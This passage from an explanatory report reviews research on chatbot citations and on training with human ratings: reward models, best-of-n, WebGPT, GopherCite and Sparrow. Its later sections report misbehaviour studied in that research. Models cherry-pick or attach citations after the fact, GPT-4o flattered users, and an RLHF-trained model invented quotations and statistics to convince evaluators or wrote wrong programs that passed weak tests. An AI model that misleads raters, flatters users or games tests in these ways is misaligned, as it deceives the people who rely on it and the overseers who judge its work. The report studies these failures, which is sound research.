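When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload, in which a model with more text in its input more easily misses the relevant passage or credits a fact to the wrong page. Their scoring may exaggerate the fall, because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A report with sparser citations would therefore score lower even if its facts were just as good.

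Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests differ too much in their questions and scoring rules for their percentages to be compared.

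Many systems divide the work on a long report among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise pages, researchers combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They checked each agent's output against its own input in three open-source systems.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts copied from a single document had lost context they needed. When the searchers summarised several documents together, 62% of the sentences contained a mistake, as did 71% of those in the researchers' notes. Combining sources is therefore probably a weak point, although AI-Q also used a weaker model for its researchers than for its orchestrator. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 38 of 50 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain.

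In AI-Q's final reports, about 31% of the errors were statements that the agent's input did not support. The rest were statements that the input supported but whose citations were missing or incomplete. Some claims that appear unsupported in such reports therefore have a source that the system found but did not cite properly.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a claim even if the model did not use that source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model relied on the document. A model may instead answer from memory and then attach whichever passage looks closest. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

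Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model and added a control. The model received five passages and answered a question, citing one passage per sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

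Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, none moved. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. Still, a model that picks sources by matching words will sometimes cite a page that shares a phrase with the claim but does not support it.

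Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often. The study was too small to detect changes under about seven percentage points, but it found no sign that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to cite the pages it used.

### Quotes, citations for every sentence and a second pass

Developers can require the model to quote its sources. GopherCite writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation, separated by special symbols. While it writes the quotation, the program allows only words that reproduce a passage from the retrieved text. This constraint prevents the model from inventing quotations. Without it, the largest model that Menick and colleagues trained quoted its sources word for word about 75% of the time. The quotation also gives readers one passage to check instead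 of a whole page.

An exact quotation can still mislead, as the phrase from the *Second Life* case did. GopherCite also writes the claim before it selects the quotation, so the quotation may only justify the claim after the fact. Menick and his co-authors acknowledge that their method does not ensure the evidence reflects the model's reason for the claim.

Exact extracts may be more useful earlier in the process. When Hirsch and colleagues gave extracts from the sources to AI-Q's orchestrator instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no loss of quality in the reports. The test covered only 50 questions, and each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain could be due to chance.

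A second option is to require a citation for every sentence, so that readers can check each claim separately and see which ones lack a source. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, possibly because the system suppressed citations to bad law. This made the sentences most likely to be false the hardest to check. In AI-Q, a one-line instruction not to use information without citations raised the share of supported claims to 69.6%, about as much as the extracts did. But a model that must cite something may attach a page that merely looks relevant, so the instruction must also allow it to leave the sentence out.

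The third option is to have a model check the draft against the sources and revise it. Checking one claim against a page is easier than writing a whole report, and the checker in the AI Overviews study agreed closely with people. But a checker can still fail in the same way as the writer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how models that grade answers can rely on what they learned in training instead of the reference they are supposed to use.

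Revision can also remove citations and supported claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested research agents that revised their own reports. After one agent, Sonar DR, reflected on its drafts, 68% of its reports had no citations left. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report. A safer second pass would change only the sentences that the checker flags. It should also look for a missing source before deleting any of them, since some will be true.

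## Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers

Unlike instructions about quoting and citing, training on human ratings changes the model itself, so that it more often writes answers people judge to be good and well supported. The papers on WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) describe the procedure for answers with sources. Both models first learned to write answers with quotations by imitating examples. Researchers then collected preference ratings, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of several answers (best-of-n) or to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

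### Learning to answer by imitation

A model that has only been pretrained can't use WebGPT's browser because it hasn't learned which commands the browser accepts. Nakano and colleagues therefore paid people to answer questions in a version of the browser that showed the same information and accepted almost the same commands. In one example, a person researching how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts runs a search, opens a page called "Gifts From Crows", quotes a passage and goes back to the results. During training, the model learns to predict the person's next command from the text of each screen.

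The team collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, 92% of them for questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each one took about 15 minutes, so the full set took roughly 1,550 hours.

Menick and colleagues avoided most of that cost. They put a few example answers into the input of Gopher, DeepMind's language model, and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters marked the good ones, and the team trained Gopher on about 5,000 of those. They stopped training after only 60 steps to keep the model's answers varied, because the reward model would later choose among several answers to the same question.

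Even a model that copied its demonstrators perfectly would only write answers as good as theirs, so raters would prefer its answers to theirs about half the time. Doing better requires information about which answers are better than others.

### What the raters did

For WebGPT, a rater read the question, the first answer and its references. The rater then judged how trustworthy the sources were and marked how relevant and how well supported each claim was. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several points, including unsupported information and coherence. Finally, the rater gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each comparison took about ten minutes.

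Raters did not have to research the facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The most important criterion for the overall verdict was whether the answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it answered the core question. Extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material mattered less.

Nakano and colleagues trained only on the overall verdict, and they merged "much better" with "better". Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps may still have made raters look harder at the claims before choosing, but for most of the project raters could skip everything except the overall verdict in 90% of comparisons.

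GopherCite's raters had a shorter form. They saw a question and two answers, each with a quotation and the title of the page it came from. For each answer, they ticked two boxes:

- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation.
- **Supported:** the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

An answer can pass either test and fail the other. GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, and it answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation it gave contained those words, so the answer was supported, but it did not explain why, and raters marked it as not plausible. GopherCite was also asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines that contain no date. Raters marked that answer as plausible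 but not supported.

If only one of the two answers passed both tests, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they chose for themselves, with advice to favour answers that were helpful, fluent and quick to read. They also had to justify the choice in at least seven words.

### Who the raters were

Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree, and checked their work during a paid trial of a few hours. Five of them produced about half of the data. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 74% of comparisons and with each other on 73%. If one person called a tie and the other chose an answer, that counted as half an agreement. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, even though they were trained and had the references.

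Menick and colleagues used a test to select raters. They rated 20 pairs of answers themselves and gave the same pairs to 100 people recruited online. To pass, a person had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of three judgements: whether an answer was plausible, whether it was supported, and which answer was better. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who provided all the human ratings used in training.

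A strict test like this makes ratings more consistent, so the reward model learns from less noisy data. But it also selects people who judge answers the way the researchers do. If the researchers tend to overlook some kind of error, the raters they select are likely to overlook it too.

### Turning choices into scores

The reward model takes a question and an answer with its references, and it outputs a single number, r. Both teams built theirs from a language model, which they changed to output a score instead of words. The scores of two answers to the same question give the probability that a rater will prefer A to B:

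P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

To train the reward model, the developers adjust its scores to make the raters' choices more probable. For each comparison, they calculate a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, so the comparisons that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, which pulls the two scores together.

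The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. If one answer to a question scores 2 and another scores 1, a rater would probably prefer the first, but it may not be true, or even good.

The WebGPT team trained its reward model on about 16,000 of the 21,548 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices by about 1.8%. If that trend continued, a gain of about 5% would require eight times as many comparisons. At ten minutes each, the extra comparisons would take more than 18,000 hours.

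The researchers trained GopherCite's reward model on 33,242 comparisons, of which human raters supplied 27,425. They generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. They hoped this would make the reward model better at checking whether a quotation supports an answer. Gopher turned each claim into a question, so "Roman Atwood is a content creator" became "Who is Roman Atwood?" A program then paired the claim with its negation, or paired two copies of the claim, one with the right quotation and one with random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 of these pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label on 87%.

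The GopherCite team also trained its reward model to predict whether raters would find an answer both plausible and supported. The model received only the question, the answer and the quotation, because the raters saw only these. Neither the model nor the raters could detect when the rest of the page changed the meaning of the quotation, as it did in the *Second Life* case.

### Choosing the best of several answers

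The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to a question, and the reward model gives them the invented scores below. The user sees answer B, which has the highest score. The last column shows how often a rater would prefer B to each of the others, calculated with the logistic formula.

| Answer | Score | Chance that a rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|
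| A | 0.2 | 71% |
| B | 1.1 | – |
| C | −0.5 | 83% |
| D | 0.7 | 60% |

Without the reward model, the user would get one of the four answers at random. Raters would prefer B to that random answer about 66% of the time, counting it as a tie when the random answer is B.

In both systems, best-of-n also chooses among sources. Each of WebGPT's attempts included its own browsing, so different attempts could find different pages. GopherCite's program took several pages from Google Search, and the model wrote answers from each in turn. The reward model then compared all the answers, so a poor first page did not necessarily lead to a poor final answer. However, best-of-64 requires writing 64 answers for every one that the user reads, and it can't produce a good answer if all 64 are bad.

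### Training the chatbot to score higher

The alternative is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when a user asks a question.

If the score were the only goal, the chatbot could drift towards unusual text that the reward model happens to score highly but that no rater has ever seen. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the one trained by imitation. In the usual form, the training maximises the average of

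r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the question and y is the answer. The chatbot in training gives the answer probability π(y | x), and the starting model gives it probability π₀(y | x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 0.2. One answer scores 1.0 and is as likely as it was under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.2 × ln 1, or 0, so its total is 1.0. Another answer scores 1.3 but is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, so its total is about 0.84, lower than the first answer's. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, because without it the chatbot could end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

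### How much the ratings improved WebGPT

In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest WebGPT model with best-of-64 to the same model trained only by imitation. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-64, they preferred it in 58%. By the formula, these rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons best-of-n did better. It lets the model try many more websites and judge the results afterwards. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from models without reinforcement learning, so its scores may have been less reliable for models trained with it. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, which best-of-n does not.

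In 56% of comparisons, raters also preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of the people it had learned from. A model trained only to imitate those people should be preferred about 50% of the time, so the team concluded that the ratings were essential, although a model can occasionally outperform the people it imitates by smoothing out their mistakes.

In another test, new raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The team removed WebGPT's citations for this test, since Reddit answers seldom have any. They considered the result less meaningful than the comparison with demonstrators because many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies, and because people on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the raters were not looking for.

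### How much the ratings improved GopherCite

Menick and colleagues measured the share of questions for which raters found the answer both plausible and supported. They used 115 short factual questions and 121 ELI5 questions that call for an explanation.

| Method | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
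| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The margins of error are about six to eight points, so the gains from choosing among many answers are clear, but the gap between the last two rows is less certain. The team suggests that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The reinforcement learning also used four times as many ELI5 questions as short ones, which may be why it helped more with explanations.

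Even with 64 attempts per question, the reward model chose a good answer only 80.0% of the time. If each answer independently had a 50.4% chance of being good, just four attempts would include at least one good answer about 94% of the time. Some questions must therefore have been hard for every attempt, or the reward model sometimes chose a bad answer over a good one. The raters' strictness also limited the score, since they found only 83.5% of human-written reference answers, supported by paragraphs that people had selected from Wikipedia, to be plausible and supported.

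The raters who judged answers to the short questions came from the same pool that had supplied the training ratings, so GopherCite's score partly measures how well it learned to satisfy those people. New raters judged the explanations, where the improvement was just as large, so the training did more than fit one group's tastes.

GopherCite's explanations were still less popular than the top human answers on Reddit, with raters preferring them 42.9% of the time. This figure is not comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues used only questions whose top answer included a link, and those answers tend to be better than average.

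### What the ratings did not measure

None of these percentages is a rate of false statements. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. They based this belief on raters finding WebGPT's answers about as accurate as the demonstrators', and on earlier research that found retrieval reduces hallucinations. WebGPT's remaining hallucinations were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

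Raters who miss subtle errors when measuring hallucination probably also miss them when comparing answers for training. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards references that raters find convincing, even if those references present the evidence unfairly.

The clearest evidence on truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3's but worse than people's. WebGPT combined search, imitation and ratings, so these results don't show how much the ratings contributed.

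### LaMDA, InstructGPT and Sparrow

Google's LaMDA learned factual accuracy from human corrections instead of preference ratings. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers read the chatbot's statements and identify claims that needed checking. The crowdworkers researched these claims with a search tool, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the statements with links to the sources. LaMDA learned to imitate both the searches and the rewriting.

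In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the artist Miró. Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names together and found no evidence of a connection. It replaced the claim with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, which the search results supported.

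After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that contained claims about the world, and LaMDA gave a link for 65% of the responses that needed one. Crowdworkers with the same kind of tools did much better. Corrections contain more information than a choice between two answers, because they show the model what it should have written. But they take more work, and a model that only imitates them is unlikely to become much better than the people who wrote them.

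*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT using preference ratings but no web search. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same request. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model on some ordinary text prediction, which largely prevented it from getting worse at other language tasks.

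On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, such as writing a summary, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained information that was not in the text, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. That information could still be true. Raters could check the output against the text, just as WebGPT's raters could check a quotation. The figures don't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the written examples. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when rating outputs for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

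DeepMind's Sparrow extended GopherCite's method to conversations. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters four possible replies, two with evidence from a search and two without. The raters' choice showed both which reply was best and whether it needed evidence, so the reward model could learn when searching was worthwhile. In use, Sparrow wrote eight replies, half of them with evidence, and showed the one with the highest combined score for quality and for following a set of rules. Sparrow and the raters agreed about 90% of the time on whether to show evidence.

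When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. A version trained by imitation scored 57% with a single reply and 76% with the best of eight, so choosing among replies again accounted for most of the gain.

Glaese and colleagues also checked whether the replies were true, not only whether the evidence supported them. Some of the researchers looked up Sparrow's claims from 100 conversations in other sources. They judged about 80% of its replies true or mostly true and 63% entirely true, compared with 44% entirely true for an untrained version without search. The check was small, and the researchers were judging their own system. The participants had asked ordinary factual questions, and the team notes that it is not hard to find errors by looking for them.

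### Error reports from users

By 2026, OpenAI was testing its chatbots partly on errors that users had reported. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday conversations. OpenAI found that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims, according to OpenAI.

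These percentages are reductions, so they do not show how many errors remained. A fall of 37.3% could mean a drop from 40 to 25 inaccurate claims per hundred, or from 10 to about 6. If the users had flagged answers from the older model, the comparison would also favour the newer one, because the test would contain many questions that the older model had got wrong.

Other medical results improved much less. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, rose only from 49.6 to 51.4 out of 100. The score on a version for clinical use rose from 32.9 to 38.4. HealthBench and OpenAI's count of hallucinated claims measure different things, so both results can be right. Evidently, a large drop in false claims does not always make medical answers much better overall. The figures also describe a model that newer ones replaced in ChatGPT on 6 August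 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

OpenAI also uses conversations that nobody has flagged. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write its own final reply to each. A program then labelled any content in the new replies that OpenAI prohibits. The test did not cover factual errors, but a company can use this method to test a model on real conversations without asking a person to rate each answer.

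These tests were all done on models before or at release. They show that OpenAI uses error reports to find difficult test cases, but not that it trains on them. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from human ratings, whether by experts or by ordinary raters. Error reports share a weakness with WebGPT's ratings, because users can report only the errors they notice. A collection of flagged conversations therefore leaves out those in which the user believed every false statement.

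## How human ratings reward answers that only look correct

Raters score an answer according to what they believe about it. If they overlook a false claim, the answer gets the same rating as if the claim were true, and the reward model learns from that rating in the same way. False answers can get high ratings because raters cannot check every claim and because they respond to style, such as a confident tone or many links. Training magnifies both effects because it favours the highest-scoring of many possible answers.

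### A few minutes per answer

WebGPT's raters worked under fairly good conditions. Nakano and colleagues paid them by the hour instead of by the task, so rushing earned them nothing extra. In surveys, most said the pay was fair and they enjoyed the work, though a significant minority found it repetitive. Even under these conditions, the raters had only about ten minutes per comparison.

Raters recruited online often work quickly. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors. The median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the request and both answers, look for at least seven kinds of error in each answer, and check doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google.

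A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and his co-authors then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may care less about factual errors, but they also find them harder to spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on factual errors.

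The researchers also mixed in some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and workers had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these answers, apparently because a bad impression of the whole answer affected their judgement of the facts. A good impression could similarly lead workers to miss errors.

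These problems are probably worse when raters lack expertise in the subject, but there is little direct evidence. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues. People in that study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

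### Confident wording

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and his co-authors gave the models instructions that the raters could not see. One asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

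| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually had the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Long words and technical terms did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

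The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between the two styles is large, however.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to favour assertive answers. There is some preliminary evidence that this happens in practice. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The two models differ in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the cause. Command's results suggest that an answer can score well without being as assertive.

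*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model sounds and its internal certainty, where 0 means no relationship. A confident tone would be useful if models adopted it only when they were likely to be right.

### Search Arena and irrelevant citations

Citations can also make an answer look reliable. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how they affect users' preferences. On a public website, users typed a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers compared 13 models and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote in about 70 languages. Only 19.3% of the requests were for a simple fact. The others included requests for analysis, recommendations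 and explanations.

To find out what users preferred, the researchers started from the logistic formula that reward models use and added terms for the differences between the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the general strengths of the two chatbots. Each d is a difference between their answers, such as how much longer A's answer is than B's, put on a common scale. Each coefficient b measures how strongly that difference is associated with users' votes. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, and a one-unit advantage in citations raises it to about 55%.

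Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. They used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Users favoured answers with irrelevant citations, which neither supported nor contradicted the claim, almost as much as answers with supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones, and either kind raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

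Many of the irrelevant citations looked plausible. Some led to a page on a related subject, and others to a page with a slightly different claim from the one in the answer. A user could not have known this without opening the page.

These results are correlations, so something else about answers with many citations may have pleased the users. The 800 conversations may also be too few to show that users penalise contradicting citations, which are probably rare (cited pages contradicted only 2.7% of the claims in the study of Google's AI Overviews).

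Users may have had good reasons for some of their other preferences. They tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071) and for those that cited community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057). The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. But a reward model trained on these votes could learn to avoid Wikipedia even where it is the better source.

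The votes still contain some information about accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search, in a general chatbot comparison and hid its citations. Over 544 votes, users had no significant preference between the two versions overall, but they preferred the version with search for factual questions, so the content of its answers must have helped. Three experts also reviewed 100 of the votes on Search Arena. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

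### References chosen to convince raters

A citation can support a claim and still mislead. Suppose five pages contradict a claim and one supports it. If the chatbot quotes only the supporting page, the claim looks well supported and the rater scores it highly. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's training rewards such cherry-picking. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and harder or more subjective questions.

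WebGPT's researchers saw its tendency to accept the assumptions in a question as an early sign that human ratings reward answers that only look correct. To test this tendency, they wrote neutral, sceptical and believing versions of questions about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. For the moon landing, the three versions asked when it happened, whether it could really be fake, and why the government faked it. The believing versions tended to get inaccurate answers more often. However, WebGPT rejected the false beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and there was no clear evidence that the wording affected how often it did either. With only 60 questions, the researchers drew no firm conclusions.

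The test also does not show that ratings caused the problem, which could have come from WebGPT's earlier training on ordinary text and human demonstrations, or from its search results. A search for evidence that the government faked the moon landing will return pages that claim to provide it.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a preference for agreement in the ratings affects the trained chatbot. If reinforcement learning with the usual penalty worked perfectly, the chatbot would give answer y to question x with probability

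π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting one. With β at 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. The share reaches 65% with β at 0.5 and 97% with β at 0.2. Best-of-n has a similar effect. Because agreeing answers always score higher, the user sees one whenever any of the n answers agrees. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59% for four answers and 97% for sixteen.

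If answers that correct the mistake score higher than answers that agree with it, training on those scores makes agreement rarer. Training also can't amplify agreement if the starting model never agrees with the mistake.

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistake to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n made the chatbot agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others.

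So these reward models favoured the correction more often than not, but the exceptions were common. Commercial reward models may do better or worse.

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the same person asks the question and rates the answers, as on Search Arena. If so, having someone else rate the answers would make the training less sycophantic, but the researchers did not test this.

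Training also magnifies the reward model's errors in predicting raters' preferences. The score can keep rising after raters stop liking the answers any better, which is called over-optimisation. To detect this, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to check answers chosen by the first. An answer that scored well because of a quirk in the first model would be less likely to score well on the second. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 answers, but the researchers expected the scores to be too high for much larger n.

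A second reward model cannot detect the raters' mistakes, because it learns from the same people's ratings. If the raters trust confident answers too much, both models will score those answers too highly.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

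The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

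Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to show that the model has become too eager to please them.

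The case shows that a leading company can miss this problem, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and that explanation is more about flattery and emotional validation than false facts. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release. Until then it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

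### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people become worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after it goes through RLHF. In one task, a small model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a computer program.

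The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question answering, including teachers, writers and editors, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer about a story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, and how much their approval of all outputs rose.

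| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Stories | Votes from a general chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy. Before RLHF, the story model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up quotations with figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed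 every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless.

A later replication casts doubt on how far the story results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to about a tenth of the average length during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given any of the story. Neither model had the information to identify the right answer, so training could improve only the argument.

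When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version that used general chatbot votes and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information, but the original paper does not mention this.

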